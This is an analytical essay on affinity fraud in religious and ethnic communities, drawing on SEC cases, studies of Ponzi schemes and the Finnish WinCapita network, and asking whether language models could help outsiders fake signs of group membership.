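# Will language models scale affinity fraud against close-knit communities?

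## What affinity fraud is and how common it is

Affinity fraud is investment fraud that exploits the trust members of a group place in one another. The group may be a congregation, an immigrant community, a military unit or a profession. The seller usually belongs to it, or appears to, and buyers accept an offer they would question if it came from a stranger. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, publishes several warnings about scams that "prey upon members of identifiable groups", including religious and ethnic communities, professional groups and the elderly. According to the SEC's *Affinity Fraud*, the investment almost always either does not exist or is sold with lies about its risks, its past results or the promoter's background.

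The elderly fit a little oddly in that list, because affinity fraud in the strict sense depends on the trust between people with a real bond. The SEC's *Investor Alert* on common ties counts groups no one has joined, such as retirees in South Florida, as possible targets. But two retirees who have never met have much less trust in each other for a fraudster to exploit than two families who have shared a synagogue for thirty years.

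Affinity frauds vary widely in size. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes promoters who took $817,500 from Hispanic investors for a supposed financial services firm, a company whose owners raised almost $6 million from nearly 80 evangelical Christians, and a Miami property developer who raised $135 million from more than 400 people, most of them in South Florida's Cuban exile community.

### Ponzi and pyramid schemes

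Many affinity frauds are Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money and call it profit. In the 1920s, Charles Ponzi, for whom the schemes are named, promised investors a 50% return within a few months on a supposed investment in international mail coupons, according to the SEC's *Ponzi Schemes*.

Suppose a man persuades ten members of his church to give him $10,000 each by promising a 10% return every quarter. He invests nothing. He spends $40,000 of the $100,000 on himself and, at the end of the quarter, pays each investor $1,000 of "profit" from the rest, which leaves him $50,000. The ten are delighted and tell their friends, ten of whom join in the second quarter with another $100,000. He spends $40,000 again, pays all twenty investors their $1,000, and ends the quarter with $90,000. His investors believe he holds $200,000 of theirs. If ten of the twenty ask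 for their money back in the same week, he is $10,000 short and the scheme is over. If nobody asks for their money back and nobody new joins, he runs out of cash in the fourth quarter.

The $10,000 the fraudster paid out after three months brought in $100,000, so the early payouts work as advertising. When investors leave their "profits" in the account, he pays nothing and only has to show the gains on a statement.

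A pyramid scheme also depends on new money, but it explicitly requires every participant to recruit. People pay to join and earn by bringing in others. If each must find six more, as in the example in the SEC's *Pyramid Schemes*, the eleventh layer needs 362,797,056 participants, more than the population of the United States. A close-knit group reaches its limit much sooner. In a community of a thousand adults, the first three layers take in 258 people and the fourth would need another 1,296. A Ponzi scheme reaches the limit more slowly, because its promoter needs only enough new money to cover the payouts and his own spending, but it too can grow only so large within one small community.

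### Insiders, endorsers and impersonators

Affinity frauds differ in how the fraudster gains the group's trust. In an insider scheme, he is a real member of the group. *$4.5M raised on trust alone* (Romero, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the SEC accused an Illinois man of running such a scheme. With no experience in the industry, he allegedly raised $4.5 million from his religious community for merchant cash advances, which are payments to small businesses against their future sales, then reported false returns and spent investors' money on himself. In a similar, older case from the SEC bulletin, a member of the Persian-Jewish community in Los Angeles allegedly took $7.5 million from just 11 investors and spent nearly $1.6 million of it on jewelry, expensive cars and VIP tickets.

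In an endorsed scheme, an outsider wins over a respected member of the group. The SEC calls this a common way into a group and adds that the leader who spreads the word may not realize the investment is a scam, and may lose money in it too. An insider can also win a pastor's blessing, but the fraudster in an endorsed scheme has no standing of his own in the group, so the scheme depends on one person's mistaken judgment.

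Remote impersonation is fraud by someone who pretends, at a distance, to be a member or leader of the group. The SEC's definitions cover both real members and pretenders, however the pretending happens. But the method greatly affects the entry cost, which is the time and money a fraudster spends to become trusted in a group. A false convert who attends services every week for two years spends most of what a real member does to gain a place, and his fraud works much like an insider's. Someone who sends messages under a borrowed name spends almost no time or money to become trusted.

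All three forms differ from romance-baiting, in which strangers build an online friendship or romance over weeks and then steer the victim to a fake investment. The SEC's *Types of Fraud* has separate entries for relationship investment scams, impersonation schemes and scams that target groups. A romance-baiter has to build trust from nothing with each victim, whereas an insider already has it and the outsider in an endorsed scheme gains it through someone the victims know. Remote impersonation is the closest to romance-baiting, since both rely on a false identity and contact through a screen, but the impersonator claims a place in a network that exists outside the conversation. The victim can therefore call another member to check, which the target of a romance-baiter can't do. Such a call is a simple form of due diligence, the checks an investor makes on a seller and an investment before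 paying.

### Where the trust comes from

In 1986, the sociologist Lynne Zucker sorted trust by its source. Some trust rests on shared traits, such as religion or ethnicity, and some on what people learn about each other's conduct and reputation through past dealings. The rest comes from institutions, which in finance would include licenses, audits and regulators. Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues (2015) applied these categories to investment fraud in *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* They expected shared traits and past dealings to matter more in Ponzi schemes, because such frauds thrive in informal settings where fraudster and victim deal one on one.

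An insider has real shared traits and past dealings with the victim. An outsider who relies on an endorsement may have neither, but the endorser has both. An impersonator can fake a shared trait, or pose as a particular leader and exploit that leader's history with the victim. A romance-baiter has to build a history with the victim from nothing, which is why the scam takes weeks.

### What a language model could scale

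A language model is an AI system that writes and converses in ordinary language. Its developers train it on vast quantities of text until it can plausibly continue any passage, then train it further to follow instructions. Current models write fluently in dozens of languages and can stay in character through a long exchange, and one operator can run many copies at once. Programs built around them can also look things up and send messages without a person directing each step. The ability most directly relevant to affinity fraud is tailoring, which means fitting a message or persona to the language, beliefs and circumstances of a person or group. At a distance, much of the evidence that someone shares a trait is text, such as a dialect or a familiar turn of prayer, which a model can easily produce, though thirty years of past dealings are harder to fake.

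Scaling affinity fraud could mean three things. A single scheme might take in more victims, either because the fraudster approaches more people or because the recruitment rate (the average number of further victims each victim brings in) rises. A single fraudster might run more schemes, which becomes worthwhile if each one takes less time and money to start. Or fraudsters might reach groups that were closed to them before because no outsider could speak the language or pass as observant. Any of these can happen without the others. A tool that let fraudsters into a small minority-language community would create new victims without making any scheme larger than before. A tool that let a fraudster run five schemes at once might do so only in communities that fraudsters already knew well.

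### What 376 prosecuted schemes show

Deason and colleagues measured affinity fraud before AI by studying Ponzi and pyramid schemes that the SEC prosecuted between January 1988 and August 2012. They searched the SEC's website for "ponzi scheme" and "pyramid scheme" and found 1,425 filings, most of which concerned the same cases as other filings. After merging those and dropping 25 cases that were neither kind of fraud and seven with no figure for the money raised, they had 376 schemes. Research assistants read the court filings and press releases and recorded, yes or no, whether the SEC had mentioned victims who were the fraudster's family or friends, shared his religion or ethnicity, or had been clients of a legitimate business. They recorded elderly victims separately. The team rechecked a random tenth of each assistant's cases. A "no" could mean that the tie didn't exist or that the SEC's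 lawyers left it out.

The median scheme had 150 investors, about the size of a congregation. It raised $14.7 million, around $87,700 from each investor, and lasted 3.1 years before the SEC went to court. The mean amount raised was much higher, at $208 million, because of a few very large schemes such as Bernard Madoff's. The median fraudster kept 13.2% of the money.

The SEC mentioned elderly victims in 17.0% of the schemes, family and friends in 10.6%, a common religion in 10.4%, a common ethnicity in 7.2% and business clients in 1.0%. At most about 36% of the schemes involved any of these, not the 46% that Deason and colleagues report. Their figure is the sum of the five shares, which counts some schemes more than once because 9.8% had two or more kinds of victim. Religion or ethnicity, the core of affinity fraud, was mentioned in between 10.4% of the schemes (if every ethnic case was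 also a religious one) and 17.6% (if none was), or 39 to 66 schemes in nearly 25 years.

The real number must be higher, because the sample includes only frauds that the SEC caught. The SEC warns in *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023) that victims often fail to notify the authorities and instead try to work things out within the group. So religious and ethnic schemes probably make up a larger share of all Ponzi schemes than of prosecuted ones, though these data don't show how much larger. The search terms also excluded affinity frauds in which the promoter simply took the cash and never paid old investors with new money. Finally, the SEC has limited staff and so has reason to prefer big cases. If it does, the median of $14.7 million overstates the size of an ordinary scheme.

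Counts since then cover Ponzi schemes of every kind. Ponzitracker's *2021 Ponzi Schemes* counts 34 that authorities uncovered in 2021, the fewest in any year since at least 2008. The website compiles cases largely from press reports and generally includes only American schemes of $1 million or more. A low count may mean less fraud or less detection. Enforcement had picked up again by the summer of 2026. *Recent Enforcement Actions Highlight Continued Focus on Ponzi and Ponzi-Like Investment Schemes* (2026), from the law firm McGuireWoods, describes a "notable cluster" of federal actions within four months, and in July the SEC announced a Retail Fraud Working Group to pursue frauds against everyday investors.

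Deason and colleagues also asked which features went with a "successful" scheme. They ran linear regressions on how long the scheme lasted, how much it raised and what share the fraudster kept. Linear regression estimates how an outcome varies with one feature while holding the others constant. Duration and amount raised are on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of −0.505 means a reduction of about 40% (e^−0.505 ≈ 0.60).

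| Feature of the scheme | Duration (log) | Money raised (log) | Fraudster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each affinity tie | 0.184 (20% longer) | 0.249, not significant | −0.011, not significant |
| Elderly victims | 0.297 (35% longer) | −0.095, not significant | 0.010, not significant |
| Mass-media marketing | −0.505 (40% shorter) | 0.139, not significant | 0.018, not significant |
| Paid recruiters or referral rewards | −0.119, not significant | 0.475 (61% more) | −0.078, weakly significant |
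| Earlier conviction for financial crime | −0.318 (27% shorter) | −0.072, not significant | 0.050, not significant |

Deason and colleagues write in their abstract that schemes with an affinity link tend to do better, whether measured by duration, money raised or the fraudster's cut, but their regressions support this only for duration. The data can hardly settle whether affinity ties bring in more money. Each tie is associated with about 28% more money raised, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from chance, and the regression explains only 1.5% of the variation in money raised, against 13% for duration. The measure of affinity is also coarse, since it counts ties to relatives, fellow believers, people of the same ethnicity and business clients equally. And because the study treats a scheme as ending on the day of the SEC's first court filing, a longer duration may reflect slower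 reporting as much as steadier trust.

Paying recruiters was most clearly linked to how much money a scheme raised. Schemes that paid commissions or referral rewards raised about 61% more than those that did not, and the fraudster's share was about eight percentage points smaller, as expected if the commissions came out of the money raised.

The result for mass media is the most relevant to language models. Schemes that advertised through newspapers, broadcasting or the internet ended much sooner, and Deason and colleagues offer two explanations. Social distance may make trust harder to build, and public advertising may make a scheme easier for the authorities to spot. If visibility shortened those schemes, AI removes a real obstacle, because a fraudster can use a model to talk privately with hundreds of people without advertising publicly. If social distance shortened them, AI reduces the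 obstacle only as far as tailoring can make the fraudster seem like a member of the group. The regression can't separate the two explanations, and every scheme in it had ended before any modern language model existed.

*The role of accounting in Ponzi schemes* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2021) is a revised version of the study, published in a journal. It keeps the 376 cases and the same medians but concentrates on faked accounts. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, regulators were about 40% less likely to detect schemes with falsified audit reports, and schemes with false financial statements raised about 30% more money per investor. The 40% must reflect how quickly schemes were detected, since the SEC eventually caught every scheme in the sample. The association's summary does not revise the 2015 estimates for affinity ties. The new results complicate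 the earlier expectation that institutions matter least in these frauds, because a forged audit exploits trust in institutions, though only 13% of the fraudsters in the sample had used falsely audited statements.

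## How a fraudster gains a trusted place in a group

Many affinity fraudsters belonged to the group long before they had anything to sell. In *Prosperity, Investments & Lending, LLC* (2024), the SEC alleges that a Georgia man ran a Ponzi scheme among Nigerian-Americans who shared his religious background. Such a man would have spent his years in the community anyway, so gaining a place in it takes him almost no extra time or effort.

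An outsider has to join the group or appear to belong to it, and appearing to belong can be quick because some signs of membership are only claims. The SEC (2020) accused three men of taking more than $27 million from about 1,200 people, many of them African immigrants. Chief Investment Officer's *SEC, DOJ, CFTC Charge Three in Ponzi Scheme Targeting African Immigrants* reports that, according to the Justice Department, the men claimed to be pastors. Anyone can claim that title, and often no central office can confirm it because many independent churches ordain their own clergy.

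A leader's endorsement spares the fraudster most of the work of winning members' trust. In *The optics of fraud*, Perri and Brody (2012) call the convinced leader the offender's "pawn", because followers assume that anyone their leader trusts must be trustworthy. They add that group members rely on trust because it lets them skip formalities, which is useful when lending a neighbor a car but dangerous when handing him their savings. They also blame projection bias, the habit of judging other people's motives by one's own. A church treasurer who would never steal from the congregation finds it hard to imagine that another member would.

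The fraudster makes the offer only then, often in the group's own religious terms. SC Media describes the case of Francier Obando Pinillo, a pastor to a Spanish-speaking community in Pasco, Washington, who faced 26 fraud counts over a cryptocurrency business called Solano Fi. According to the indictment, Pinillo told people the idea had come to him in a dream. It is then awkward for a member to ask for audited accounts, because doing so may seem to question the pastor's faith as well as the finances.

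### INDXcoin

The Denver pastor Eli Regalado and his wife, Kaitlyn, created a cryptocurrency called INDXcoin and sold nearly $3.4 million of it, mostly to other Christians. The fullest official account is the Colorado Securities Commissioner's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024), which opened the state's civil case. Its details are allegations, though the judge ruled against the couple in September 2025.

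Regalado had standing among Christians before he launched his cryptocurrency. According to his church's website, he found his calling in prison some twenty years earlier. The formal signs of that standing were much more recent. The couple ran a marketing firm that helped clients raise money on crowdfunding sites, and in October 2020 its name changed from the Mad Hatter Agency to Grace Led Marketers. On December 30 of that year, Regalado's church, Victorious Grace, became a registered nonprofit. The church had no building and no employees besides the couple, who broadcast its services on YouTube and Facebook. Regalado says the idea for the coin came in October 2021, when "the Lord brought this cryptocurrency to me." Sales began in January 2022, about a year after the church's registration.

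Those dates could suggest preparation, but they also fit a man whose religion was taking over his working life. *God told them to sell crypto. Their investors lost everything* (Savchuk, 2026) quotes Regalado describing the voice of God as "a thought that is not my thought." Introducing an interview with Savchuk in *The Backstory*, Alvarez (2026) writes that the couple still insist they did what the Lord told them to. If they are sincere, Regalado was not faking his piety.

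The offer was religious from the start. Regalado told investors in a video that God had instructed him, "Take this to my people for a wealth transfer." The complaint alleges that he promised them up to a hundred times what they "sowed," and that he used religion to answer questions that might have led to due diligence. When investors asked on the project's online forum about its progress, the couple told them to have faith. When lawyers warned Regalado that the coin was a security and would have to be registered, he wrote on the forum that God said, "No, it's a utility coin" (a token people buy to use, which the couple believed did not have to be registered).

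Regalado also used the reputation of a firm outside the church to gain trust. He announced on the forum that Hacken, which audits cryptocurrencies, had "proofed" the coin. Hacken had given it zero out of ten, then 5.4 after the couple revised the code. Investors who paid about $1.50 a coin believed each was worth at least $10. According to the project's own literature, 30 million coins were in circulation, so backing them at $10 each would have taken $300 million. The couple held $30,000 at most.

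Regalado reached other congregations, where he had less standing, through their leaders. The complaint alleges that he arranged meetings with other pastors, offered them incentives to invest and sought access to their parishioners. The couple also paid at least $374,000 in commissions between January 2022 and July 2023. The recipients included a pastor in a Denver suburb, a person the regulator linked to a church in Tulsa and the head of a Christian mentoring program. So INDXcoin began as an insider scheme and came to resemble an endorsed one as it spread. Unlike the unwitting endorsers in the SEC's warnings, some of these people earned money from the sales, though they may still have believed in the coin.

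Sales came to about $1.6 million in 2022 and $1.8 million in the first seven months of 2023. A state forensic accountant testified at the civil trial that more than $1.3 million was spent on things unrelated to the business, according to the Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2025). Regalado acknowledged the spending in a January 2024 video statement, which Harper's' *ethernal damnation* (2024) reprints. "Those charges are true," he said, explaining that half a million dollars went to the tax authorities and a few hundred thousand to a home remodel "that the Lord told us to do."

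The Block's *‘The Lord told us to’* reports that the court held in April 2025 that INDXcoin was a security under state law, and on September 12 ordered the couple to repay nearly $3.4 million. The court also barred them from private securities transactions in Colorado for twenty years, according to Westword's *Denver Pastor and Wife Ordered to Pay $3.4 Million*. The Denver DA's Office's *Denver Grand Jury Indicts Married Couple in Alleged Multi-Million Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2025) announced a 40-count criminal indictment that July. The civil judgment does not decide those charges.

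AI appears twice in this story, but it did not help Regalado gain anyone's trust as a fellow believer. The coin's literature advertised an "AI-based data procurement mechanism." The couple, who represented themselves at trial, cited court cases that do not exist, which Westword presumes came from AI software. Sales began in January 2022, some ten months before the release of ChatGPT, the first language model that the general public used in large numbers.

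### Three cases charged in 2026

Three cases charged in September and October 2026 also concern religious communities. *SEC charges wannabe N.J. broker in affinity fraud case* (Kelly, 2026) summarizes the SEC's complaint against Ernest Ossei Boateng, who allegedly raised about $16 million from more than 200 people, mainly Christians of Ghanaian heritage in New York and New Jersey. The investors included taxi drivers, home health care workers, students and a prayer group. Boateng had failed two licensing exams in 2016 and never registered with any regulator. He allegedly ran a Ponzi scheme, spending more than $5.8 million on himself and using about $6.6 million to pay earlier investors.

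The second is the $4.5 million merchant-lending case from Illinois. At least 23 people invested, nearly all from Orthodox Jewish communities in three states. According to Romero, the SEC alleges in its complaint that they trusted the defendant "due to their social or community connections with him." In December 2021 he showed investors a presentation that claimed returns of 36% to 65% per deal. His companies had completed their first deal only a month earlier and had never made a profit.

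The third defendant is Cristian Popescu, a pastor whom federal prosecutors in Seattle accuse of defrauding church members of $13 million through a startup, Followone Inc. According to the International Business Times UK's *West Coast Pastor Indicted After Allegedly Scamming Church Members* (2026), they allege that Popescu invoked God to attract investors, though the startup's online marketplace didn't work. All three cases rest on allegations.

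| | New Jersey (Boateng) | Illinois merchant lending | Washington (Popescu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Insider scheme, also a Ponzi scheme | Insider scheme | Insider scheme |
| Alleged amount | About $16 million | $4.5 million | $13 million |
| How the defendant allegedly gained trust | Shared faith and Ghanaian heritage | Social and community ties, word of mouth | Position as pastor, appeals to God |
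| How long that took | Four years at most in the US: arrived around 2016, selling by January 2020 | Not stated | Not known |
| AI tool | Kelly's summary of the complaint mentions none | Romero's summary of the complaint mentions none | Not known |

The SEC's silence about AI is weak evidence on its own that the defendants didn't use it. To win a fraud case, the SEC has to show that the defendant lied to investors, and its lawyers have little reason to say what software he used to write the lies. The dates are stronger evidence. Boateng was allegedly selling by January 2020, and the Illinois defendant took money from November 2021 to January 2023, so neither could have used a modern chatbot to win his first investors.

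Court cases will continue to lag in this way. The median Ponzi scheme in Deason and colleagues' sample ran for 3.1 years before the SEC went to court, and the Illinois case took almost five years from the first investment to the complaint. If a fraudster used a language model to get into a congregation in 2025, a typical delay would put the complaint in 2028. Charges filed in 2026 therefore mostly describe how fraudsters gained trust before these tools were common, and the absence of AI from them is weak evidence of what fraudsters are doing now.

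### Signs that are hard to fake

Boateng's investors could see that he was Ghanaian and a Christian, but not whether he was honest. The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta studied this problem in *Trust in Signs* (2001). People deciding whether to trust a stranger look for visible signs of the qualities they can't see, and a cheat has good reason to copy those signs. They therefore have to judge whether the signs are real as well as whether the person has the quality.

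A sign is good evidence if people with the quality can show it cheaply and a mimic can't. Let B be what someone gains when others believe him, c_m the cost of the sign to a real member and c_i its cost to an impostor. The sign separates the two when

c_m < B < c_i.

Real members find a sign of membership worth showing, and impostors don't, when it is easy for members but too hard for impostors. Someone who grew up speaking Twi, a Ghanaian language, is fluent without effort, while an outsider needs years of study. But the effort an impostor needs, c_i, depends on the channel. Speaking Twi over dinner still takes an outsider years to learn, but texting in it takes almost no effort with a language model that writes good Twi.

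Religious groups set many such tests, intentionally or not. Strict churches and sects demand things that seem to benefit nobody, such as odd clothes, restricted diets or a day without work. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) that these demands drive away people who want a community's help without contributing to it, which leaves a more committed membership. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) tested a version of this idea on 83 American communes, most from the nineteenth century. They found that religious communes with more of these requirements lasted longer, but secular communes with more of them did not.

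Members of a strict group are therefore often right to trust one another more than they trust strangers. They are still vulnerable to affinity fraud, for two reasons. First, B is much larger for a fraudster. A rule that puts off someone who wants free meals and help with moving house may not put off someone who wants two million dollars, which is roughly what a fraudster keeps from a typical Ponzi scheme in the sample of prosecuted cases. Second, the same two years of attendance serve for every victim in the congregation, so a fraudster doesn't have to repeat them for each one.

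The other reason is that the tests measure membership rather than honesty. Keeping the Sabbath for thirty years is excellent evidence that a man is devout, but much weaker evidence that his investment fund exists. The victim infers from the signs that the man is a member, and from his membership that he is honest. The second inference can be wrong even when the first is right, as it is with a dishonest insider. Regalado was a pastor, and the three defendants of 2026 allegedly belonged to the communities they sold to, so none of them had to fake membership. A language model can help a fraudster fake the signs, but an insider has little need of that help.

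An outsider's chance of gaining a group's trust depends partly on which signs the group relies on to decide whom to trust. Some signs consist only of text, sound or pictures, which a fraudster can produce from anywhere. Others require him to be there in person, to have years of history, or to have relatives whom the members know.

| Sign of membership | What it consists of | What an outsider needs to fake it |
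|---|---|---|
| Religious vocabulary, dialect, knowledge of customs | Text | Study, or a capable language model |
| A clerical title, a church website | Text and image | Very little |
| An accent, a familiar leader's voice | Voice | Practice, or a cloned voice |
| Dress, photographs at services | Image | Clothes, or generated pictures |
| Weekly attendance, work on committees | Presence | Months or years in the same place |
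| A record of kept promises and repaid loans | Years | Years of keeping promises |
| Parents, in-laws or old schoolmates in the group | Kin who vouch | Marriage, or relatives who will lie |

The lower rows of the table protect a group only if its members use them. Members of a village congregation do so without trying, because everyone knows the new man's family, but members of an online congregation can't. Victorious Grace Church existed almost entirely as text, voice and image, although its pastor also gave presentations in person at other churches. According to minutes from the Colorado Division of Securities, Regalado missed a court hearing because he was in Zambia pitching finances to another online church. Members who know their pastor only through a screen have little to judge him by except the signs in the upper rows, which fake videos and messages of clergy also imitate.

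### Does the church tie sell the investment?

Dearden, Jasperson and Miller, in *Mechanisms of Affinity Fraud Victimization*, tried to measure what draws people to an investment offered by a fellow churchgoer. They surveyed American adults online in the last week of March 2020, with quotas for sex, race and ethnicity. Of the 2,253 people who started, 1,030 gave usable answers. Most of the others rushed through the questions or gave up.

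Respondents read about two men and chose which they would invest with. Andrew needs money quickly for a startup. He goes to the respondent's church, where he is well respected, and he is friends with many of the respondent's friends. Others in the church are investing with him. The respondent knows nothing about his education. He says his machine-learning software trades commodity contracts so well that he expects returns of 50% to 300% a year. Jim is a stockbroker whom the respondent doesn't know personally. He has a finance degree and expects returns of about 6% a year from mutual funds.

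Andrew won 373 votes, or 36.2%. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how each trait changed the odds of choosing him, meaning the chance of choosing him divided by the chance of not choosing him. They measured religiosity with five questions on matters such as attendance at services and private prayer. Each additional point raised the odds by 4%, with or without controls for age, income, education and other traits. The scale spans 21 points, so under the simpler of the two models, about 30% of the least religious respondents would choose Andrew, compared with about 49% of the most religious.

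Religiosity mattered, but it explains only about 1% of the variation in who chose the man promising 300%. Nearly a third of people with little or no religious life would still have given him their money.

General trust, measured by asking people how much they trust others, had no significant effect. In the fuller model, each step up the five-point scale went with 11% higher odds, but the margin of error runs from 7% lower to 32% higher. The abstract nevertheless counts trust as a factor "to a lesser extent," which the results don't support. If the null result is right, it fits the theory of affinity fraud quite well, since the fraudster exploits people's trust in their own group, and someone can trust their group a lot while trusting strangers very little. The survey's single question couldn't distinguish between these two kinds of trust.

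A 60-year-old respondent had about 40% lower odds of choosing Andrew than a 30-year-old. This fits poorly with the idea that affinity fraud happens mainly to old people, but a startup with trading software may appeal more to the young.

The survey's design is a larger problem because Andrew and Jim differ in nearly everything at once: credentials, personal ties, urgency and especially the promised return. Everyone read the same two descriptions, so we can't tell from the survey how many people chose Andrew because he went to their church and how many because he offered at least eight times as much money. Religious respondents may have liked the church tie, cared less about degrees, or found large promises easier to believe. The survey also opened at an odd time, two days after American share prices hit their pandemic low on March 23, so Jim was recommending mutual funds during a crash.

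An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning each respondent an adviser who does or doesn't belong to their church, does or doesn't have the degree, and promises a return of either 6% or 50%. The difference in responses to a fellow member and a stranger making the same offer would measure the advantage of membership itself, which an impostor hopes to gain with little effort.

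## How members recruit one another

Once a few members have invested, a fraudster can leave much of the selling to them. They receive a payout or watch their balance grow and mention it to a brother-in-law or a colleague, who trusts them far more than he would trust a salesman. Court filings seldom record who told whom, which makes this stage hard to study. The best evidence comes from WinCapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that ran from September 2003 to March 2008. People could join only if an existing member invited them, and after the collapse the police asked thousands of investors who had invited them. *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (Rantala, 2016) uses their answers to trace how the scheme spread from person to person.

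### WinCapita

Hannu Kailajärvi, a computer programmer with no background in finance, presented WinCapita as an investment club. He told members that it made money by betting on horse races and, from 2005, by trading euros against dollars, but he did neither. Members saw their accounts grow by several hundred percent every six months, and had to leave their money in for six months before withdrawing any. More than 10,000 people joined, about one Finn in 500. They paid in €104 million and withdrew €89 million, according to Rantala (2017), *Keeping Up with the Ponzis*. Kailajärvi then shut down the website and fled the country. A Finnish court convicted him of aggravated fraud in 2011.

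WinCapita's members invited friends, relatives, co-workers, neighbors and people they knew from hobbies or religious communities. About a tenth of investors lived within a kilometer of the person who had invited them. The scheme was not an affinity fraud in the narrow sense, because its members had no single religion or ethnicity in common, but it shows how an investment spreads among people who trust one another in a population much larger than a congregation.

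The police file has more than 53,000 pages, most of them interviews. Officers asked investors who their sponsor was (the club's word for the member who invited them), whether they had sponsored anyone, and who stood above their sponsor. From their answers, Rantala placed 5,523 people in the network, roughly half the membership. The police had approached 43% of the interviewees themselves, probably often because these people had withdrawn large sums or played an active role. The average sponsor had brought in 3.72 people in the full data, but 1.94 when Rantala counted only investors who came forward on their own. Neither average is exact, because the lower one leaves out every recruit the police had to call in, and even the higher one leaves out the members Rantala could not place.

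A WinCapita sponsor received €200 for each recruit and 20% of the profits on whatever the recruit invested. Sponsors earned nothing from the people their recruits went on to invite, so WinCapita was not a pyramid scheme. Both rewards were only entries in the sponsor's account until the sponsor withdrew them. Members did not have to recruit, and three quarters of them never did. The rules required sponsors to know their invitees personally and banned members from publicizing the club on websites or forums or by mass email.

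### How long members waited

Rantala knew the month in which both people joined for 1,248 pairs of sponsor and recruit. The median recruit joined seven months after the sponsor, and the average gap was 10.7 months. Because members could not withdraw anything for six months, Rantala concludes that most people joined after their sponsor had made a profit.

For many members, though, the profit was probably just a figure on the club's website, since only 26.5% of the interviewed investors ever withdrew money. The longest chains of invitations had 15 links and the scheme lasted 54 months, so each link in those chains took less than four months on average. At least some of the people in them must therefore have recruited others within six months of joining, before they could withdraw any money.

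Payouts were Kailajärvi's largest expense by far. He returned about 86 cents of every euro he took in, most of it to a minority of members, who could then truthfully tell their friends they had been paid.

### A few members brought in most of the others

| People recruited | Members |
|---|---|
| None | About 4,100 |
| 1 | 650 |
| 2 to 4 | 498 |
| 5 to 10 | 179 |
| 11 to 20 | 64 |
| 21 to 40 | 26 |
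| More than 40 | 8 |

The 277 members who recruited five or more people made up 5% of the network and brought in at least half of it. The 1,425 sponsors recruited about 5,300 people in total, and those who recruited four or fewer could have brought in at most 2,642 of them. The most active sponsor recruited 120.

Rantala found that the number of recruits per sponsor followed a power law, at least for sponsors with five or more. The probability of recruiting k people was proportional to k^−γ, with γ estimated at 2.38, so sponsors with 20 recruits are about a fifth as common as sponsors with 10 (2^2.38 ≈ 5.2). Under most other common distributions, sponsors with 20 recruits would be far rarer, and a sponsor with 120 would be practically impossible.

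Most of the top recruiters had jobs or positions that put them in touch with many people every day. They included sales representatives, corporate managers and people active in religious communities. The median income of those who recruited at least ten was €52,000, compared with €32,800 for members who recruited nobody. Some of that gap may be money from WinCapita, because the 2007 income figures include withdrawals that investors reported to the tax office.

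### Fifteen steps against 161

Rantala then tested how much the shape of this distribution mattered. He generated random networks with the same number of investors, share of sponsors and average number of recruits per sponsor. The only difference was that recruits per sponsor followed a Poisson distribution, in which about 80% of sponsors recruit between two and six people and nobody recruits 120.

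The program started from the founder and counted one step for each round of invitations. The idea reached everyone within 15 steps in the real network, compared with an average of 161 in the random networks. After ten steps, 4,177 people had joined in the real network, compared with an average of 136 in the random ones. The Journal of Finance version, Rantala (2019), gives the same step counts for reaching everyone and the same membership and sponsor rewards. The seven-month median comes from the 2016 working paper.

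Rantala's explanation is that well-connected people are likely to hear about a scheme early, because many others could invite them, and then pass it on to many people at once. He also modeled how this affects the fraudster's cash, assuming that everyone deposits the same amount and that the scheme pays each existing member a fixed share of that deposit at every step. The scheme could pay 12.5% per step in the real network but only 2.4% in the random ones. The average member of the real network joined about halfway through and collected eight payments, which at 12.5% each use up the whole deposit. When a scheme spreads slowly, early members collect for much longer, so each payment has to be smaller.

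The figure of 161 makes ordinary word of mouth look slower than it would be. In the random networks, a quarter of members recruit 3.72 people each, or an average of just under one recruit per member. Such a scheme barely replaces itself, adding about 30 people per step, and it often dies out. When that happened, Rantala had the program redraw the latest round and carry on. If every member had recruited 1.5 people, with no exceptional recruiters, the scheme would have reached the same size in 18 or 19 steps, by simple multiplication.

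The recruitment rate among early members matters most, and the prolific sponsors helped by raising it. The average number of recruits per member in a finished scheme is always close to one, because everyone who joins has exactly one sponsor, so we can learn almost nothing from it. Rantala's breakdown of recruitment by distance from the founder is more useful.

| Sponsors between member and founder | Members | Share who recruited anyone | Recruits per member |
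|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 396 | 25.0% | 1.58 |
| 4 to 7 | 1,137 | 28.7% | 1.43 |
| 8 to 11 | 3,036 | 23.7% | 0.81 |
| 12 to 15 | 204 | 12.3% | 0.32 |

For comparison, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *The rate of communication*, estimated that an investor passes ordinary financial news on to 0.32 others on average, according to a summary by the asset manager Alpha Architect. News that spreads at this rate soon stops spreading. WinCapita's early members each recruited almost five times as many people on average, even though they had to persuade them to hand over money as well as listen.

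The dates on which investors joined suggest that the fall in the later rows came from late joiners running out of time, since people who joined in the scheme's last weeks had hardly begun to recruit when it collapsed. Rantala suggests two other reasons, that late joiners may have found their friends were already members or may have had fewer friends to invite. Either would mean that the scheme was running out of people, but it was clearly still growing quickly. In Rantala's sample, 43% of investors joined in 2007 and another 26% in the first two months or so of 2008, a monthly pace more than three times as fast. The sample may exaggerate the acceleration, because few late joiners had withdrawn anything and so they had more reason to go to the police. The scheme kept growing even after a television journalist suggested in September 2007 that it might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors told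 the police that the broadcast had strengthened their faith, because the authorities took no visible action afterwards.

In a congregation of a few hundred people, the size of the group would set the limit, and better persuasion would not move it.

### Whose invitation counts

People put more money into WinCapita when their sponsor was richer, older or better educated than they were. In *Keeping Up with the Ponzis*, Rantala compared investors who had the same sponsor, so a particular sponsor's charm can't explain the difference. Recruits whose sponsor earned more than they did invested an extra 6% to 12% of their own annual income. The effect was strongest when the sponsor earned only slightly more, which suggests people were trying to keep up with someone they considered an equal.

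The victims were not easy targets. Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues (2023), in *Household Responses to Phantom Riches*, used government records to show that the victims' average income before the scheme began was 60% higher than the adult population's. They were also better educated, and the men scored about as well as other Finnish men on the army's intelligence test. The victims included university professors, a former chief of defense and professional investment advisers.

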